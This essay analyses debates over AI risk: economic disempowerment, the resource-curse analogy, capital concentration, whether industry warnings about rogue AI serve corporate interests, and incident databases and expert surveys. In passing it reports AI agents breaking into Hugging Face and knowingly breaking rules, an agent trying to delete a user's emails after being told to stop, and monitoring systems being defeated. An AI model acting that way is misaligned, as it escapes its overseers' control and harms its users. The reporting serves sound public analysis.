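Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers. Rulers know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and income from AI companies would have less to fear from its citizens and less to gain from educating them.

A failure in one of these areas can spread to the others, since companies can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Fixing one area can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the supermarket's software already does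 that.

They argue from a series of plausible incentives, and most of the later steps they describe have not happened. They propose ways to check the argument, such as tracking what share of major business decisions AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. If companies gave AI more work but people kept making the important decisions, that would be evidence against the argument.

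### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Their citizens are often poorer and their institutions weaker than the country's wealth would suggest, which economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect. A state that relies on taxing workers has a reason to build schools and roads, because these help workers earn more and pay more tax. It would lose that reason if its money came from AI profits instead, and companies would have no reason to offer good pay to people they don't need.

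Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. So resource income lets a government neglect its people and stay rich, but doesn't force it to neglect them.

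Drago and Laine cite research that says rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts much easier to stop. They also think AI would cause a stronger resource curse than oil does, because oil runs out and needs people to extract it, while AI keeps improving and could replace officials and soldiers too.

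In this account, a few people stay in charge, at least for a while, and live on rents from everyone else. Under gradual disempowerment, even the owners may end up with little control, so this account is closer to the fear of greedy owners. Gradual disempowerment can still follow if owners first stop needing the public and later stop understanding the systems that make them rich.

Drago and Laine also see a steep rise in the share of a government's revenue that comes from AI companies as a warning sign that it is becoming less dependent on its people. For comparison, company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

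### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most warnings about superintelligence describe one decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a "perfect storm" that includes manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. In a hypothetical case, years of AI-written fraud could teach people to ignore messages from their bank and their government. When a cyberattack then shuts down payments, nobody believes the official instructions, and a problem that would have lasted two days turns into a panic.

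If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work on scams or surveillance are also working on the risk of catastrophe, and much of the quarrel over priorities is unnecessary. However, she does not try to locate the critical thresholds. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, so a list of harms is not enough to show that they would not recover from the next shock. Her account also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people's decisions could matter less and less without any collapse, while shops stayed full and elections continued.

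### How the owners' share could grow

The economic part of these scenarios depends on who owns the machines. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, the rich pull further ahead because they save more and earn better returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right once AI and robots can do all work.

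Until now, workers have benefited when the rich saved. When the rich invest their savings in hammers, for example, there are only so many workers to swing them, so each extra hammer earns its owner less and each worker becomes more valuable. If robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding both without their returns falling or workers becoming more valuable.

Suppose a wealthy group owns 30% of all capital, such as shares, machines and buildings, and earns 5% of all wages. Capital brings in 40% of national income and work the other 60%. The group then receives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of national income. If AI takes over all work, wages disappear and the group receives 30%, even though its share of capital hasn't changed.

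Now suppose that all capital earns 10% a year. The wealthy group saves four fifths of its income, so its capital grows by 8% a year. Everyone else saves half, so theirs grows by 5%.

| | Wealthy group's share of capital | Wealthy group's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Before full automation | 30% | 15% |
| At full automation | 30% | 30% |
| 25 years later | 46% | 46% |
| 50 years later | 64% | 64% |
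| 100 years later | 88% | 88% |

Everyone else's capital grows more than elevenfold in the first 50 years, so as a group they lose influence but don't become poor. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and without wages or state support they would have no income.

Wealth is also very unequal in practice. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel reason that if all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

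### Can voters and governments stop it?

People might resist these changes. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe many effects that make the problem worse and almost none that slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise, and American screenwriters have already bargained and gone on strike over the use of AI. Countries will also react differently, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections may help it cope with the disruption.

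This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome because, as Jedlička accepts, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals in wealth and military power. People can also resist most effectively while employers and armies still need them, but the harm may not be obvious until after that.

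Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It has put its oil income into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains a democracy. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and honest, capable officials before it found oil, and that few countries can match this. They cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

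That study gives today's democracies some reason for hope, since they would also start with working institutions. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not whether a democracy can last when the state does not need its people at all.

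Trammell and Patel think it can. They point out that power may also come from the ability to cause destruction, which could remain widespread after most people's work has lost its value. They hope societies can find a safer way to keep power widely shared. Redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work.

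In the example above, a tax of about 2.8% a year on the wealthy group's capital would hold its share at 30%, if the group did not change how much it saved. But the capital can leave. Factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere, and they can move faster when growth is fast. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the capital as the other. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that an effective tax would need agreement between countries, and that the country attracting the most capital might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

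All of this depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, and past evidence suggests that machines and workers mostly complement each other. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital is not a close substitute for labour in the US. If even a few essential jobs still required people, pay for those jobs could rise enormously, and workers as a whole might get a larger share of income than they do today.

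But those estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, and AI companies are trying to remove that need. A preference for human teachers or nurses would help only if parents, patients or governments still had the money and a reason to pay them. Rising wages would not settle the question either. Kulveit and colleagues show a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones.

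## Do warnings about rogue AI serve the companies that make them?

Many of the people who warn that AI could escape human control work for the companies that build it, or used to. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

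Critics on the left and the right replied that the warnings are good for business. They make four separate charges: that the warnings advertise AI, attract investors, bring in rules that shut out competitors, and shift blame from companies to machines.

### Danger as advertising

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx makes the first two charges in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), arguing that stories of escaping agents and coming disaster generate press and impress potential investors. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, explains why such stories could also persuade customers, who may assume that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can handle their email. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

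In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already accused AI's builders of boasting. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

In 2019 OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release. It later released the model, and nothing much happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In 2026 Anthropic gave a similar reason for letting only a few vetted companies use its Mythos model. Both announcements were good publicity, but Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and the makers of those systems could check the flaws themselves.

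The economist Noah Smith thinks the warnings are terrible advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines turning away a salesman and calling the FBI because the man's microwave, though it cooks perfectly, paralyses the buyer's family and might destroy the human race.

Which of them is right depends on the customer. A model that its maker considers dangerous may well impress a bank that wants software to find flaws in its systems, while it probably won't impress a parent choosing a homework helper. But a company can also impress the bank by publishing test results, without warning of extinction.

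### Warnings and the sale of shares

Anthropic's founders had a lot of money at stake. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after Coxon resigned. It raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion. OpenAI is expected to go public in 2027.

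A column in Mint argues that AI leaders highlight the dangers to attract buyers for these share offerings, because they have too few examples of AI earning immediate returns for the businesses that use it. But Anthropic could make a better case to investors with its revenue, which rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

The timing is also less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic confidentially applied to list its shares in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. Amodei could still have timed his essay to suit the share sale.

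If the warnings attracted investors, other news had a larger effect on how much they thought Anthropic was worth. In early October, possible buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Nobody knows what they would have offered if Anthropic had not warned about extinction.

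Some critics point to Anthropic's share prospectus, which devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Long lists of risks are normal in these documents, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders may sue a company that hides a risk. However, it is very unusual for such a list to include extinction.

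Anthropic's prospectus is also evidence against the investor charge, because it presents fear of AI as a threat to profits. It warns that a serious accident with any company's AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders' letter to shareholders comes closer to what Marx and Serazio describe, since it says of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

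### Rules that keep competitors out

Andreessen's best-known argument compares AI regulation to the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers gained from it because it removed their legal competition. Andreessen likens the Baptists to people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers to chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He expects the executives to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis.

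Nafeez Ahmed makes a similar charge from the left in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes one from the right. Chatbot subscribers have sued the largest AI companies over an alleged pact to slow down.

The argument was stronger in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of ability (Fortune, 2023). The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would exempt small companies and cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

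A company that grows past the threshold could still face heavy costs. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, which would be 40% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. Anthropic's proposal requires at least one independent evaluator, but not that level of spending.

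The American Conservative also questions the independence of METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the July attack. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. This connection is relevant, but METR has not obviously gone easy on Anthropic. One of its researchers defeated Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR published the result.

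### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes when the government could block a model:

- The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
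- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could intervene.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would have let AI companies pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. It reports that the draft would also have replaced state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

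Safety advocates were mostly unimpressed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. The draft gave officials much less power than that bill did to write new rules or to shut a model down in an emergency.

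Bullock also suggested that a company might have an innocent reason to want such powers limited if it didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had cause for concern, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

The draft fits Andreessen's theory badly, because bootleggers want heavy rules that their competitors cannot afford, and Anthropic asked for fairly light ones. It does suggest a more ordinary kind of self-interest, since Anthropic warns of a danger to all humanity but proposed a law that would rarely have interfered with its own models. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

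Anthropic has since changed its position. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to reword the part of its draft bill on state laws, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, arguing that regulators should be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, and that states should be free to demand more than federal law does. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge from whether it lobbies for these stricter rules than from either essay.

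### Who gets the blame?

Atal Ahmadzai makes the fourth charge in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026). He argues that when companies describe software as an agent that "goes rogue", people stop asking about flawed procedures, reckless competition and weak regulation. He compares this to the way courts came to treat corporations as legal persons, which he says helped the people behind them avoid responsibility.

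OpenAI's statement that no human directed the July attack fits this description. In court, however, warnings make a company easier to blame, because it cannot claim that an escape was unforeseeable after warning about one for years. California's attorney general is already using the warnings of OpenAI's current and former employees in this way. If executives talk about rogue AI to avoid responsibility, they are taking a considerable legal risk.

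### Warnings from people with less to gain

The fear of rogue AI is much older than the companies. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose people gave it instead of the one they meant, and act too fast for them to stop it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and added that the first one would need to be docile enough for people to control. Andreessen himself notes that the current panic about AI is not the first.

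The journalist Mark O'Connell spent months listening to Bostrom and others make these arguments more than ten years ago, when they had almost no AI products to advertise. He writes in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that he did not believe them, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how old the arguments are. Richard Seymour, another critic, writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. The companies therefore did not invent these fears to sell chatbots, though they may since have found them useful.

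Some of the people who warn most loudly have little to gain from AI companies' success. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, and David Krueger both work at a university in Montreal. Krueger told The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, that he wants an immediate and indefinite international halt to developing more powerful AI. Such a halt would be a disaster for Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders.

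Forlini reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken".

Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but it doesn't make him right. Forlini and other journalists complained that he named no particular project and produced no documents. The AI researcher Gary Marcus points out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon's three years inside the companies qualify him to describe what people there think, but that some of his other claims are speculation or outside his expertise.

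Andreessen answers the point about independence by saying that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", so they have a stake too. This objection is fair for organisations whose donors share their fears, but weaker against someone like Hinton, who was already famous and could have kept a well-paid job.

The industry is also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued against an industry-wide slowdown, saying that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. If talk of extinction sold AI in general, Meta would have the same reason to join in. Such talk may instead help a company that wants to be known for safety. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices. That reputation helps when companies compete for a small number of researchers.

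Actions are usually better evidence than essays. OpenAI paused its largest planned round of reinforcement learning after its security incidents. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said no incident had prompted it. Both decisions could give competitors time to catch up. But Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), so investors did not seem to expect much damage.

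Other actions fit the warnings less well. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's first essay, and said that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). That figure is low for a company that describes the danger as existential, although computing power is an imperfect measure of effort because some safety work needs many people and few computers.

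### Does the motive matter?

A speaker's financial interest in a claim matters for how far to trust them, but it can't settle whether the claim is true. Suppose 30% of a dentist's patients have a cavity, and she earns money from each filling. If she recommends a filling, how much more likely should the patient think a cavity is?

| | Recommends a filling if there is a cavity | Recommends one if there is none | Chance of a cavity, given that she recommends a filling |
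|---|---|---|---|
| A careful dentist | 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 79% |
| One tempted by the fee | 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 39% |
| One who recommends a filling to everyone | Always | Always | 30% |

The greediest dentist's recommendation is worthless as evidence, so the patient is back at 30%. She would be wrong to conclude that her teeth must be fine. If the dentist has an X-ray, the patient can show it to somebody else, and then the first dentist's motives hardly matter.

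Outsiders could examine what happened in the July attack by reading the agents' transcripts, but no comparable record exists for a forecast of extinction. In 2025, when critics accused Anthropic of "safety theater", Amodei replied that people can already verify some of the company's claims but that others depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. His motives matter most for claims about the future and for claims about unreleased models that only insiders can examine.

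The same test applies to people who deny the danger. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, which benefit if governments leave them alone. Zuckerberg would have to slow Meta's work if he supported a general slowdown. President Trump, who calls fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", relies on an AI boom that his supporters in the industry say is driving the economy. Independent writers have less to gain, but they need readers. The news site Zeteo put Marx's essay behind a paywall, next to one by Nate Soares, who is selling a book about extinction.

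Andreessen admits that attacking people's motives is not enough, and argues that AI is only mathematics and computer code, so it cannot want anything. Seymour similarly says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. These arguments concern the danger itself, so readers can judge them without knowing who profits. But neither writer answers people who define a system's goals by its behaviour alone.

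### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Even sincere warnings could do harm if they drew attention away from fraud, job losses or overcharging. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Marcus thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made present harms worse.

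The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain, with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

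The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
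|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Whether AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Whether AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely they are within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| How serious they would be | 2 | 1–10 | –0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| How serious they would be | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

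The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses, 69 in all, that the researchers had registered in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The one fall in the table is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

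This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about other harms, at least for the few minutes of an experiment. It is weak evidence about the effect of months of heavy coverage like that of September 2026. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, donors or legislators, so their experiments also could not test the more serious version of the complaint, that warnings about rogue AI take up limited news space, funding and legislative time. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee that spends its only free afternoon on superintelligence cannot hold a hearing on insurance software that day.

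Governments can apparently deal with both rogue AI and the use of AI to extract wealth, since the FTC sent out its orders on personalised pricing soon after warnings about rogue AI peaked. They might have done more in a year with fewer warnings, but nobody has measured that.

Warnings about extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

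A law written to prevent catastrophes can leave out smaller harms. Mother Jones points out that Anthropic's draft would not have let the government block a model on the grounds that criminals use it for fraud. States could still have passed their own fraud laws under the draft, but Congress might have been slow to start on another AI law after passing this one.

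## Which danger do incident records, experts and the public rank higher?

Public records of harm contain far more cases of people deliberately misusing AI than of AI systems acting against instructions, but most of the people misusing it are fraudsters, not AI companies. Experts rank the two dangers almost equally. The public seems to worry more about jobs and other everyday harms than about extinction, though people's answers depend a lot on which question they are asked.

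### Counting incidents

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that collects reports of harms and near misses from AI in use. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database has numbered its incidents consecutively since it began, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026:

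| Theme | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation for money | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Driverless cars, robots and other physical machines | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 |
| Agents, hacking and security failures | 11 |
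| Civil rights and automated decisions by institutions | 8 |
| Prices, jobs and profiling | 5 |

Neither danger features much. The last row contains the kind of case that critics of AI's owners have in mind, such as claims that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations keep prices high. The row on agents includes both misuse by criminals, who used AI for ransomware, and an apparent case of misalignment, in which an agent tried to delete its user's emails after she told it to stop.

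Scams clearly extract wealth from the public, but they support the complaint against AI companies only when a company makes money from them, as Meta allegedly did by selling ads to scammers.

A tally of incidents also gives every case the same weight. Suppose pricing software overcharges 10 million shoppers by $2 each. The total is $20 million, as much as about 1,300 frauds that each take $15,000. The frauds could add 1,300 entries to the tally, while the overcharging would add one, or none if nobody noticed it.

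Atherton warns that the groups don't measure how often harm occurs. The May–July batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because fake election videos there led him to search the local press for older cases. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to an earlier roundup, so the pace of additions has risen by more than a third in half a year, though some of that rise may come from more searching.

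### Who caused the harm, and did they mean to?

An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the database by whether a human, an AI or something else caused the harm, and whether the cause was intentional. About half count as intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, mostly fraudsters, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. According to MIT's timeline, the share of incidents caused by humans and the share caused intentionally both rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

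This trend fits the view of AI as a tool in the wrong hands, but much of it comes from software that generates video, voices or images. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) describes a count by the news site Cybernews in which 179 of 346 reported incidents in 2025 involved deepfakes, convincing fakes of real people. Deepfakes are easy to report because the victim often discovers the trick, whereas someone who pays a personalised price, or whose AI agent quietly cheats, may never find out.

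The labels also do not match the two sides of this debate. A driverless bus hitting a wall is an unintended harm caused by an AI, but the bus may not have had a wrong goal. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to label. A coder could blame the agents, which knowingly broke rules, or OpenAI, which isolated them badly. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that many critics blame such incidents on the companies' lax security. The label for the most important case therefore depends on the dispute that the count might help settle.

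MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how incidents are sorted. Two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents, then agreed on the right answers. Their first ratings of the severity of harm had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The eight language models tested did best on the questions about cause, where each matched the agreed answers more often than the two people had matched each other. That is encouraging, but 10 incidents are too few to show how the models handle disputed cases.

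A different method of collecting incidents gives very different results. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, searches posts on X for signs of AI systems scheming against their users. It found more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). By late August it had found over 1,600 for the year. Most came from software developers, and most had done no serious harm (Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026)).

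The rise in July does not prove that AI systems became less obedient. If twice as many people used agents, and each agent misbehaved as often as before, the count would double. People may also have posted more because agents were in the news. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă* points out that posts on X give only a partial picture, but no comprehensive public system for recording incidents exists.

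Incident counts depend as much on how a database defines an incident as on how it searches for them. The OECD gathers incidents from the news and lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Because the OECD's monitor counts job losses as harm, it classified as an incident an anonymous, unverified story about a company that replaced most of its programmers with AI. If every layoff that an employer blames on AI counted, economic harms would soon outnumber all others.

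The most useful records are private. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents overstepped acceptable limits. Companies also hold the data that would show whether they charge customers personalised prices. Public records probably undercount both dangers, and nobody outside the companies knows which danger the records undercount more.

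### A panel of 272 experts

The most direct comparison comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this twice, first assuming no new safeguards against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

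The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the 24 risks. The brackets show the 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

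Saeri and colleagues report that the figure for misalignment fell 8 points to 9%, which implies that it started at about 17%. The one-point gap between misalignment and concentration of power is far too small to rank them. The two averages also come from partly different people, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 80 claimed expertise in concentration of power and 125 in misalignment.

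In one question, all the experts chose the three risks from the whole list that worried them most over the next five years. Of these experts, 23.5% chose the concentration of power, second only to the 26.8% who chose weapons and cyberattacks. Misalignment was not in the top five. This is the study's best evidence that experts rank the owners' power above misalignment, at least until 2030. People who fear superintelligence may expect the worst to come later.

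"Dangerous capabilities" came joint fourth on that question and highest in the table, but it can't be assigned to either side. It covers AI that can deceive people, attack computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Some of the experts' worry about misalignment may therefore be counted in that row.

Experts expected safeguards to reduce every risk, but the figure for concentration of power stayed above 10%, while the figure for misalignment did not. One expert said this was because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical fixes cannot easily reverse that. The difference is again small, and experts may have imagined different safeguards because the study's description of them was deliberately vague.

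### What the panel meant by a catastrophe

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did damage on a similar scale to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy. These figures therefore cover human extinction together with lesser disasters, such as a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody, and none of them is the chance of extinction alone.

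This makes the two dangers hard to compare even where their percentages match. An expert could give concentration of power 18% because a few companies might cause huge financial losses, or because one group might seize power permanently. Saeri and colleagues accept that their examples are not equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

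Readers also can't combine the panel's estimates into one overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and conditions that make one worse often make others worse too. A single cyberattack, for example, might count as a weapon, a dangerous capability and a result of racing. The panel estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 – 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but the panel made no such forecast.

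The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and recruited the other respondents through public self-nomination and professional networks. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are likely to worry about it more than their colleagues. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a company at the forefront of AI. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a panel today might rate misalignment higher.

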